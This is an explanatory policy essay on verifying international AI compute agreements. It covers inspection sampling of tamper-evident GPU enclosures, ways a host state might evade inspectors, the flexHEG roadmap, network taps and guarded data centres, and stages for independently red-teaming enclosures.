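If the host has altered 1 per cent of the trays and inspectors always notice an alteration, each inspection has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing. The chance of finding nothing 299 times in a row is just under 5 per cent, so 299 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered tray. The table shows the number needed in other cases. The first two rows are for 550 altered trays out of the 10,000 at the 100-megawatt site.

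| Fraction altered | Chance of noticing | Inspections for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 100% | 53 |
| 5.5% | 50% | 108 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,990 |

The formula slightly overestimates the number of inspections needed when the sample is a large share of all the trays. For example, finding at least one of 10 altered trays among 10,000 would take about 2,600 inspections rather than 2,995.

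If each inspection took an hour, ten inspectors could do 299 in about four working days and 2,995 in seven or eight weeks. A run that needs hundreds of trays is therefore fairly easy to catch at a site of this size. But a small forbidden project is easier to hide in a larger legal fleet, because the state needs the same 550 trays however many it owns. If it had a million GPUs in 250,000 trays, the altered ones would make up only 0.22 per cent, and inspectors would have to examine 1,361 trays even if they never missed a sign of tampering.

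The calculation also assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of noticing tampering at each inspection. That is reasonable if they miss it through tiredness or bad luck, but a state would probably use one method on every tray. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the inspectors' equipment can detect that method, and that if it can, they notice every tampered tray they inspect. The average chance of noticing is still 50 per cent, but 598 inspections now give only about a 50 per cent chance of detection instead of 95. More inspections would barely help, so the parties would do better to spend the money on a second kind of examination that works on a different principle.

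Inspectors also sometimes mistake intact enclosures for tampered ones. Johnston and Garcia point out that inspectors who are quicker to suspect tampering will wrongly accuse more hosts. If inspectors wrongly flagged 1 per cent of intact enclosures, 299 inspections would produce about three false accusations. They would find about the same number of genuine cases if the host had altered 1 per cent of the trays. The parties would therefore need a slower and more reliable examination to settle disputed cases.

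Remote checks, such as the signed "all OK" signal described earlier, can cover every enclosure. In what Harack and colleagues call a "liveness ping", each device must every few seconds use its secret key to answer a challenge from the inspecting side. Physical inspections would then mainly have to find trays whose keys had survived a break-in or been copied.

### How the host could spoil the sample

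The calculation is valid only if inspectors choose at random from all existing enclosures. If the host chooses, it can present 299 intact trays, and the inspection proves nothing. Advance notice is nearly as bad, because the host could use the time to repair the selected trays. Instead, both sides could make the selection together. Each would choose a secret number and give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it before either revealed its number. The sum of the two numbers would determine which serial numbers to inspect, so neither side could control the selection.

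To choose trays by serial number, inspectors need the register of devices mentioned earlier. The host could try to get altered trays off the register by reporting them lost, burned or scrapped. At the 100-megawatt site, losses of half a per cent a year would add up to 250 trays in five years. Those trays hold 1,000 GPUs, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six and a half months. In *International Security Applications*, Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The parties could also agree to treat each missing tray as an altered one, and to limit the number missing over the whole agreement.

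Repairs give the host a legitimate reason to open enclosures. If, as assumed earlier, one hardware interruption in ten kills a GPU, about 540 trays a year at this site would need opening, almost as many as the 550 in the example. If inspectors supervised the repairs, they could also examine repaired trays more often than others. If the host had altered 100 trays, all during repairs, inspectors would need to check only 15 of the 540 repaired trays for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered tray. They would need to check 299 if they chose from the whole site.

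A host could also use false alarms to hide tampering. Johnston and Garcia describe burglars who shake a bank's windows every night until the police stop responding, and then break in. A host could similarly cause harmless alarms, perhaps by letting the hall overheat, until inspectors treated them as routine. To prevent this, inspectors could respond to a random share of all alarms, however ordinary they looked.

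Cameras would make it harder for the host to open the trays secretly, because the host would have to defeat the cameras too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trusted party could install tamper-resistant cameras that show whether anyone touches the hardware but reveal nothing about the computation. Like the trays, however, a camera needs a tamper-evident enclosure, which Johnston and Warner classify as another kind of seal. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) argue in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* that seals and standard encryption do not protect monitoring data well enough in international safeguards.

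Inspections work only if the host lets inspectors in. In January 2026, the IAEA told Iran that without declarations, reports and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material, according to an agency report (2026). Its Director General told the IAEA board in June 2026 that the agency had stopped all in-field verification in Iran in February. Under an AI agreement, remote checks might continue for a while after a host expelled inspectors, but the parties would have to decide in advance how long to rely on those checks.

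### A weakness planted before delivery

Inspectors at the data centre look for changes the host made after delivery. But the host, or a manufacturer working for it, might have planted a weakness earlier. Johnston calls this a backdoor attack and notes that it can happen during design, manufacture, shipping or storage.

Nuclear experts have faced a similar problem with information barriers, devices that measure a warhead and show inspectors whether it is genuine without revealing classified details. Johnston and Warner think making such a device reliable and able to protect secrets takes real effort but is certainly possible. They consider it much harder to get inspectors to trust its results when the inspected country builds, controls and operates it, and they suspect this problem may have no solution. In their view, the emphasis on safes and trusted containers shows a misunderstanding of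 the problem.

That is a serious objection to relying on an enclosure, although they do not say which attacks they have in mind. An AI agreement could avoid part of the difficulty because the host would not have to build the enclosures alone, even though it would still control and operate them.

Inspectors cannot simply check a finished chip because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. One destructive method is to photograph a layer under a microscope, remove it and photograph the next. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding nothing wrong with one does not guarantee that the other is sound. Simpler chips with much larger features are easier to image reliably, which favours a simple guarantee processor made with older technology, though it might be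 too slow to inspect all the traffic of a modern accelerator.

Random selection for destructive examination can still catch sabotage on a large scale. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices and examiners took the sample of one in a thousand mentioned earlier, the chance of selecting at least one altered device would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance would be 99 per cent for 5,000 altered devices but only about 10 per cent for 100. Examiners would need to destroy 53 trays to have a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of 550 altered trays among 10,000. At $433,000 each, the 53 trays would cost $23 million, about half a per cent of the cost of the site's racks. The cost would be lower if examiners could save some of the GPUs.

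These figures assume that examiners recognise an altered device and that an attacker needs many altered devices. Harack and colleagues warn that random inspection cannot protect a system in which one altered device would give an attacker access to all the sensitive data. The chance of selecting that device would be one in a thousand.

Devices must also reach the data centre unchanged. Aarne and Petrie propose that factories ship them in tamper-evident packaging and that customers receive randomly chosen devices, so that nobody could direct a sabotaged batch to a particular buyer. Inside the factory, representatives of each bloc would watch production, and some machines could be switched to making a different chip only with the international body's permission. Chips would go to randomly chosen test facilities not run by the manufacturer. An attacker would have to defeat several of these measures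 at once. Petrie and Aarne expect that supply chains would need extra protection if enclosures were fitted to existing machines, because the accelerators would leave the factory unenclosed.

### Designing the device together

Inspectors can examine samples to check whether a factory followed the design, but this wouldn't reveal a weakness in the design itself, because every device would have the weakness and still match the drawings. Aarne and Petrie cite two US encryption standards in which people have suspected the National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses. They think such weaknesses would be even harder to spot in an enclosure, because the science of physical protection is less developed than cryptography.

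They therefore suggest that rival states design the enclosure together from the beginning and justify each choice to one another. If one team wanted a gap in the mesh near a connector, for example, it would have to explain why the gap was better than the alternatives, and the other team could insist on closing it.

Rivals have worked together on this kind of technology before. Harack and colleagues note that American and Soviet teams jointly created and tested mechanisms for nuclear verification. A joint US–Russian working group on tamper-indicating devices later met in Moscow, where Johnston explained how to test seals for weaknesses (*Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, 2006).

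Joint design takes time, however. Work on equipment to verify the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles began years before the two countries signed it. Joint design also teaches the host's engineers how the enclosure works, which would help them attack it. The parties would have to accept this risk, since the host will own thousands of enclosures and could learn much of this by taking them apart.

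### Duplicate parts from rival makers

If the two sides cannot agree on a design, each could make its own version of the critical parts. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that locks if their outputs differ. A secret flaw in one processor would then be useless unless the other had the same flaw. But either bloc could stop the device by making its processor give wrong answers. The three-processor majority vote mentioned earlier avoids this, but only if both blocs accept the third manufacturer.

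The component that compares the outputs also needs protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. If the host's bloc had planted a weakness in its own enclosure, its engineers would still have to get through the rival's. The second layer guards against sabotage, but it may not make the device much stronger than one good enclosure, because the host may already know how to defeat the layer its own side made.

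Two layers would also cost more and make cooling and repair harder. Aarne and Petrie think an increase in overhead from 5 to 10 per cent would not make the approach unworkable. That may be optimistic, since the high estimate for a single enclosure per tray was already 18 per cent of the price of the racks.

Duplicate parts can also reassure a host that fears spying. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could build its own monitor for a network connection. Both monitors would produce cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic, but only the host's would keep a readable copy. If the fingerprints differed, both sides would know that one monitor was faulty or rigged.

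Other sensors could leak information too. Harack and colleagues warn that somebody could extract data from a GPU by measuring its power use a thousand times a second, or locate a secret military site from precisely timed sound recordings. The host could reduce these risks by releasing only averages, or by keeping the raw readings inside a system that both sides had checked. An inspector's visit should worry the host less. Harack and colleagues expect that a person walking through a data centre would see little beyond the building's layout, the equipment and its connections, which the inspector is there to check.

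### Open or secret designs?

Both sides need to examine the design before they can trust it, but makers of physical protection often rely on secrecy. Secrecy is easier to justify for an enclosure than for a cipher. Nobody knows how to prove that an enclosure is secure, and an attacker who has to locate every sensor will spend more time and ruin more samples. Publication would also help people outside the agreement, such as thieves who want a model's weights. Once 10,000 trays are in use, a flaw in the enclosure wall is harder to fix than a software flaw, which may need only an update. Even Johnston and Garcia, who favour frank reporting of weaknesses, recommend publishing a version without the details that would help an attacker.

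The best argument for openness is that secrecy would mostly exclude independent experts who might find a flaw and report it. Aarne and Petrie, writing about the oversight of production, point out that the main attackers would be the participating states, which would know how the system worked anyway. The same applies to an enclosure that both sides have designed. Harack and colleagues suggest paying large rewards to anyone who finds a serious flaw, and think public testing could be more thorough than any testing even the great powers could do alone. A state planning to cheat would not report a flaw it found, but someone else might find the same flaw and claim the reward.

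If the enclosure's design is secret, the other side also has to trust its maker, which an agreement between rivals is meant to avoid. The parties therefore have to share the design with each other, but they still have to decide whether to publish it.

The two sides could publish the enclosure's design. Each enclosure would still have its own key and its own random pattern in the wall, so knowing the design would not reveal any particular device's secrets. Inspectors could wait until they arrived to say which enclosures they would check, and could keep some of their tests secret. This would make cheating riskier, because the host could not be sure of hiding damage from a test it had not practised against. The tests would have to avoid revealing the host's own secrets, and the host would probably want a neutral party to confirm that they did.

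Publication is safest early on, when fixing a flaw would mean changing a prototype rather than replacing thousands of enclosures. Johnston and Garcia complain that their team often received a seal only after the manufacturer had finished the design and started production, when it was usually too late to fix anything. They also received too few samples, sometimes only one, which they had to return undamaged. They say an effective assessment needs dozens or even hundreds, because testers have to destroy some. Johnston and Warner add that the organisation that develops a security device should not be the one that decides whether to use it.

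## Is a tested enclosure a necessary milestone, and what would show it had been reached?

A flexHEG needs a tested enclosure, and so does any guarantee that has to hold after a state has expelled the inspectors. An agreement that only requires checks on past use could probably do without an enclosure around each accelerator if the parties guarded the building and monitored its network instead. But that alternative also depends on physical security, and nobody has tested most of it either.

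### The flexHEG roadmap

Petrie and Aarne propose a programme costing $10 million to $100 million, divided into four projects.

| Project | Person-years of work | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | Nothing else in the plan |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 | The enclosure |
| Log of every computation | About 24 | The guarantee processor |
| Software that checks the log against the rules | 4–14 or more | The log and the guarantee processor |

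Petrie and Aarne estimate that the enclosure accounts for only 5 to 11 per cent of the work, although everything else depends on it. The estimate is low because it covers only a "best-effort" adaptation of existing methods, such as seals, locks and cameras. They give no estimate for an enclosure that could stop an openly hostile state.

Engineers can start building the other projects before the enclosure is ready, but no one can rely on them without it. Petrie and Aarne suggest developing the log on an ordinary programmable network card and securing it later. A late enclosure would therefore delay the use of a flexHEG more than its development.

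They also suggest that software running in the protected areas of existing processors could verify some claims as a stopgap while the hardware is under development, particularly if intelligence agencies looked for cheating and extra sensors checked the results. This looked more promising in April 2025, before the TEE.fail attack showed how cheaply someone with access to a server can forge such evidence. The stopgap therefore needs physical protection as well.

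### The 2027 goal

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might still be using them to develop AI after that, so a device that arrived too late would miss most of this hardware.

They expected the enclosure project to produce usable results in one to three years. If flexHEG components proved easy to fit to existing machines, deployment could follow two to four years after the start. Protection built into new accelerators would take the 3.7 to 7.9 years given earlier for redesigning the chips and displacing the old ones, or longer if the world's stock of AI chips grew more slowly than it has been.

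The table converts these estimates into dates.

| Result | Time needed | If work started in April 2025 | If work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable tamper-evident enclosure | 1–3 years | Spring 2026 to spring 2028 | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| Deployment on existing machines | 2–4 years | Spring 2027 to spring 2029 | Early 2029 to early 2031 |
| Built-in protection displaces older chips | 3.7–7.9 years | End of 2028 to early 2033 | Autumn 2030 to late 2034 |

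Even with an immediate start, only the quickest retrofit would have met the 2027 goal. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a secure enclosure on a current accelerator. Large-scale deployment in 2027 is now very unlikely unless somebody has a finished design they have kept private.

Some of the work estimates may now be too high because of progress in AI. IFP cites evidence that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months. The log and the checking software are mostly programming, so they may now need far fewer people than Petrie and Aarne assumed. The enclosure would benefit less, because people still have to drill holes in prototypes and run them in a data centre for months. The enclosure could therefore end up taking the longest, although it was the smallest project in the plan.

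### Monitoring the cables and guarding the building

The most detailed alternative is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, be able to guarantee that a highly capable state has not tampered with a device. The draft therefore treats seals and physical unclonable functions as useful extra layers, never as the only defence.

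The system works in four steps:

1. Network taps, the devices described earlier that fingerprint the traffic on a data centre's cables, send the verifying side signed fingerprints but not the data itself.
2. The host stores the original data.
3. The verifying side later picks some of the fingerprints at random. The host must feed the matching data into an isolated group of computers, and cannot substitute other data without changing the fingerprint.
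4. Those computers repeat the declared work and release only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether an approved model produced the output.

The parties can compute each fingerprint on several devices from different suppliers and compare the results, so neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. If the host disconnected a tap, the verifying side would notice that the fingerprints had stopped.

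This system could check more than a flexHEG that only counts operations. Cankaya thinks totals reveal too little about secret development, and wants to be able to identify every pass of data through a model. The parties could then check compliance with a rule such as "run only approved models". The equipment should take weeks or months to install and cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

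Physical security would move from the tray to the building. The parties would continuously monitor the perimeter, the people who enter, the equipment they touch and the cabling of the taps. Sensors would detect suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers, which the host might be using to send data past the taps. Inspectors would check random samples of the sensors and seals. Cankaya suggests that the guards could come from diverse backgrounds, and that members of an inspection team should watch one another.

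The idea has support beyond MIRI. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum system of this kind, with monitoring devices outside the chips and a separate cluster for checking. Many people working on verification therefore no longer see an enclosure around each accelerator as the first thing to build.

### What the alternative costs and misses

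Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost. For the site with 100,000 Rubin GPUs, that is about $1 million, compared with at least $117 million for enclosures.

The comparison leaves out the cost of guards. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people. If the site needed ten posts, and each guard cost $300,000 a year, the same as the inspectors in the earlier estimate, guarding it for five years would cost $75 million. The building-level approach still looks cheaper, but by less than a factor of a hundred.

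Taps on the outside cables also cannot detect work that stays inside the building. A state could train a forbidden model there and never move it out, perhaps using it to help with its own research. Taps on the internal network would reveal more, but that network carries far more data, and Cankaya expects those taps would have to be introduced in phases.

Another way to find hidden work is to make the host overwrite all of its machines' memory, erasing any undeclared model, and prove that it has done so. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 24 hours for a machine with NVIDIA's GB200 chips, because its disks are slow to write. A weekly wipe would then take up 14 per cent of the machine's time. Skipping the disks would cut the wipe to about 43 minutes, or 0.4 per cent of the machine's time, but inspectors would need some other way to show that no model was stored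 on them.

False alarms would be a problem here too. A fingerprint might fail to match because the host cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit, or the checking software made a mistake. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating each mismatch until they can tell what caused it.

### Designs that combine the two

In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues propose sealing accelerators in a pod larger than a tray but smaller than a building, with a gateway that checks the pod's traffic. The pod would still need a tamper-evident enclosure and inspectors to check it. But each site would need far fewer enclosures than if every tray had its own, and the gateway would not have to interpret what happens inside each accelerator.

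In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025), one of flexHEG's designers, also proposes protecting a whole data centre. Processors, GPUs and network chips can already produce signed statements about themselves. Aarne would link these into a single description of the site, and add access controls that outsiders could verify and tamper-evident cameras whose footage they could view. This would need new technology. It would also need precise standards, because governments cannot require or negotiate over a property that nobody has defined.

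Aarne's proposal relies on statements from machines that the host controls, so the cameras would have to show that nobody had attached a probe to a server. But a camera may not have a clear view of a technician leaning into a rack. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that statements from the machines are unlikely to be enough on their own against a state that controls the data centre. Measurements from outside the machines may be harder to manipulate. The account also identifies a need for defences such as enclosures.

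Petrie and Aarne mention that the "secure enclosure" could in principle be an entire data centre. So everyone here accepts that the hardware needs a protected boundary, but they differ over where to put it and how much to trust the devices inside.

### What only an enclosure on the accelerator can do

The table compares a guarded building with an enclosure around each tray. It assumes that both work as intended.

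| What the host tries | Guarded building with taps | Enclosure around each tray |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the results of a hidden job over a cable | The taps record the traffic | The guarantee processor logs the job |
| Attaches a probe to a circuit board | Guards or cameras may notice | The sensors detect the intrusion, or an inspector finds the damage |
| Carries accelerators out of the building | Guards stop them at the door | The trays remain sealed, but inspectors must notice that they are missing |
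| Expels the inspectors and keeps the hardware | No protection | Only a tamper-responsive enclosure can disable the accelerators |
| Builds a secret site with unregistered chips | No protection | No protection |

The clearest difference comes after an expulsion, because a guarded building is secure only while the guards are there. If the state with the 100-megawatt site sent them home, it would immediately have 40,000 unprotected GPUs. Cankaya designed the MIRI system for covert adversaries, so it isn't meant to handle an open expulsion.

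But the first enclosure in the flexHEG roadmap would only be tamper-evident, so it would not handle this either. At large sites, at least, the parties can use guards, cameras and taps instead of a tamper-evident enclosure, but these can't replace an enclosure that destroys the accelerators when someone breaks in, which is harder to build.

Enclosures also suit small sites better than guards do. Staffing two guard posts would take ten people and cost about $3 million a year. At a site with 1,000 GPUs, that is $3,000 per GPU per year, whereas the low estimate for enclosures was about $230. Guards and cameras would also be difficult to introduce at military sites, and they cannot easily monitor every accelerator during shipping and storage.

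Governments could avoid this problem by concentrating their accelerators in large data centres. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents *Plan A*, a proposal for how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, all new and existing AI chips would go to secure data centres that both countries could audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Guards would then be affordable, and the case for enclosing every tray would be weaker. Without such an arrangement, enclosures would be useful for accelerators outside large data centres.

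### Who is building what

Few groups are publicly working on enclosures for accelerators, and the best known is TamperSec. It advertised for an engineer to design sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests a mesh of the kind used in security modules. The advertisement gives no test results, and there is no published attack on the philanthropically funded prototypes mentioned earlier either. The flexHEG prototype that measures power use is a test of monitoring, not of an enclosure.

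More work is going into monitoring from outside the chips. The engineering firm Amodo Design is building a pilot system that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm has also reviewed the 17 pieces of engineering that this approach needs under *Plan A*. Only four were active, according to *Fides*, an open-source software project that tries to fill some of the gaps. Six of the 17, including shielding, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits, are entirely physical, so software cannot help with them.

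According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo's review graded physical security and audits as not on track, along with methods for assuring that taps are correctly installed. So the work that would let a guarded building replace the enclosure is behind schedule as well.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is setting up what may be the most relevant test. It is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The equipment is supposed to verify where the GPUs are, how the institute uses them and which model they are running. It includes a programmable network card and a replacement for the server's management module, which starts before the main computer and checks its firmware. Petrie and Aarne had suggested both components as possible locations for a guarantee processor, but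 warned that an attacker might find it easier to falsify the management module's readings, because the main flow of data does not pass through it.

The institute's red team, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, will decide what to attack. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the two sides will agree before testing on how to publish the results, including failures. The planned targets include debugging ports, replaced memory chips, forged attestations, false power readings and physical tampering. The whole project should take 18 months.

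This is much better than a manufacturer testing its own product, but it will not test a secure enclosure, because the published design does not contain one. The project's stated targets cover the accuracy of estimates based on power use, the detection of moved GPUs and excess traffic, and the repair of serious vulnerabilities, but none sets a standard for resisting physical intrusion. The attacks could still provide a valuable baseline. If the red team can tamper with an unenclosed server in an afternoon, for instance, a later test could measure how much time an enclosure adds. Lucid acknowledges that the system is not good enough for a treaty.

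Governments could pay for more tests of this kind. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. IFP responded by proposing a government-industry consortium to create hardware testbeds, run prize competitions and build a fully verifiable data centre. These are recommendations and do not show that anyone has funded the work.

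### Five stages towards the milestone

"A tested enclosure" could mean anything from a box on a laboratory bench to protection for an entire data centre. The stages below cover a tamper-evident enclosure around a tray and divide the milestone into results that outsiders could observe.

| Stage | What would show it | Nearest public evidence in December 2026 | Publicly met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooled prototype | A sealed tray runs at full power and detects intrusion | The ENFORCER, which encloses a small server without GPUs | No |
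| Live operation | About 30 tray-years of normal work without a false alarm | Ten days of radio sensing on one server | No |
| Independent attack | Outsiders publish how they attacked it and what each break-in cost | Lucid's planned tests, on servers without enclosures | No |
| Manufacture both sides can check | Rival states examine the design and random production samples | Joint US–Soviet work on nuclear verification equipment | No |
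| Deployment at scale | Inspectors monitor thousands of enclosures at working sites | None for AI hardware | No |

Developers already have parts of the first stage. Immler and colleagues built a cover that detects small holes, and Iceotope built a sealed, cooled chassis for AI hardware. Nobody appears to have publicly combined the two at anywhere near the 10,000 watts of a Vera Rubin tray. A classified programme may have gone further, but the parties to an agreement could not rely on results they had not seen.

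A successful prototype would not show that the enclosure could work in a data centre, because its designers might have adjusted the alarm threshold for one tray in a quiet room with a steady load. A working data centre has thousands of trays whose temperatures rise and fall together. The second stage therefore uses the false-alarm test suggested earlier, in which 360 trays run for a month.

The operator would learn little about repairs in that month. At the rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, the 1,440 GPUs in those trays would have about 16 hardware interruptions. If one in ten led to a repair, technicians would open only one or two enclosures. To practise opening and resealing enclosures 30 times, the operator would have to run the test for well over a year or open some healthy trays.

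Months of operation without a false alarm would also not show that an enclosure is secure, because one whose sensors had all failed would produce the same result. To test its security, somebody has to attack it.

### What a convincing attack would measure

The attackers should be independent, know the design and have enough trays to ruin some. Cankaya points out that a real attacker could practise in secret on copies and would use only methods that had proved reliable. The test should let its attackers do the same, and record the cost of practice separately from the cost of the final attack.

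For a tamper-evident enclosure, the most useful test would be a blind one. The attackers would open some trays, hide the damage and return them among untouched ones, and inspectors would try to pick them out. If the inspectors found all five of five altered trays, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that they could detect that method at least half the time, because

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

is the chance of finding all five if their true success rate were only 50 per cent. Finding 20 out of 20 would show a rate of at least 86 per cent. The inspectors would also have to clear nearly all the untouched trays, since they could score perfectly on the altered ones by rejecting everything.

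Even the lower rate would be useful, because at that rate checking 108 trays would probably expose the state that had altered 550. However, each group of five altered trays tests only one method of attack. A different method could leave no trace, so several teams should attempt attacks, each on its own trays. With real Vera Rubin trays, five altered and five untouched trays would cost about $4.3 million per method. Cheaper boards could replace the GPUs in most tests, as long as they gave off as much heat and the enclosure was the same.

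The teams should also report how much longer the first tray took than the tenth. This would give the first public estimate of the marginal cost of circumvention. For a state that can freely buy unsealed trays, the target suggested earlier would be about $433,000 per tray.

If a university team broke into the enclosure, a state could too, but the team's failure would not show that a state would also fail. The milestone should therefore be resistance to a stated amount of effort, such as six months of work by 20 specialists, rather than a simple pass. Governments could then judge how much further a national laboratory might get.

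### From tested samples to a working system

The red team would probably attack units that engineers had assembled by hand. A factory making thousands might change the glue, loosen a tolerance or include a deliberate weakness, and the earlier results would no longer apply. The fourth stage therefore requires both sides to examine random samples from production and repeat some of the attacks on them.

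How hard this is depends on how suspicious the parties are. Cankaya would never trust a foreign chip, even after inspection. If both states took that view, no single monitoring chip inside the enclosure could satisfy them, and each would have to supply its own. Two less suspicious states might accept one simple chip made with older technology.

Even with sound manufacturing, scale would remain a problem. Lucid considers going from two servers to 100,000 accelerators an unsolved problem, and expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and the checking of each installation. A sensible intermediate step would be to enclose one hall of a few hundred trays and operate it for a year under the proposed inspection rules. The host could, with the organisers' permission, secretly alter some trays to test whether the inspectors notice during their ordinary work.

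If the five stages took four years, newer chips would probably have replaced the tested accelerators in the most advanced AI development by the end. A new tray might give off more heat or have its connectors in different places, and its enclosure would need new tests. Petrie and Aarne recommend matching the standard dimensions of server trays and racks, which would let developers keep more of the design. Developers could then reuse much of the evidence about the wall and its sensors, but would have to repeat the tests of cooling, false alarms and any new openings.
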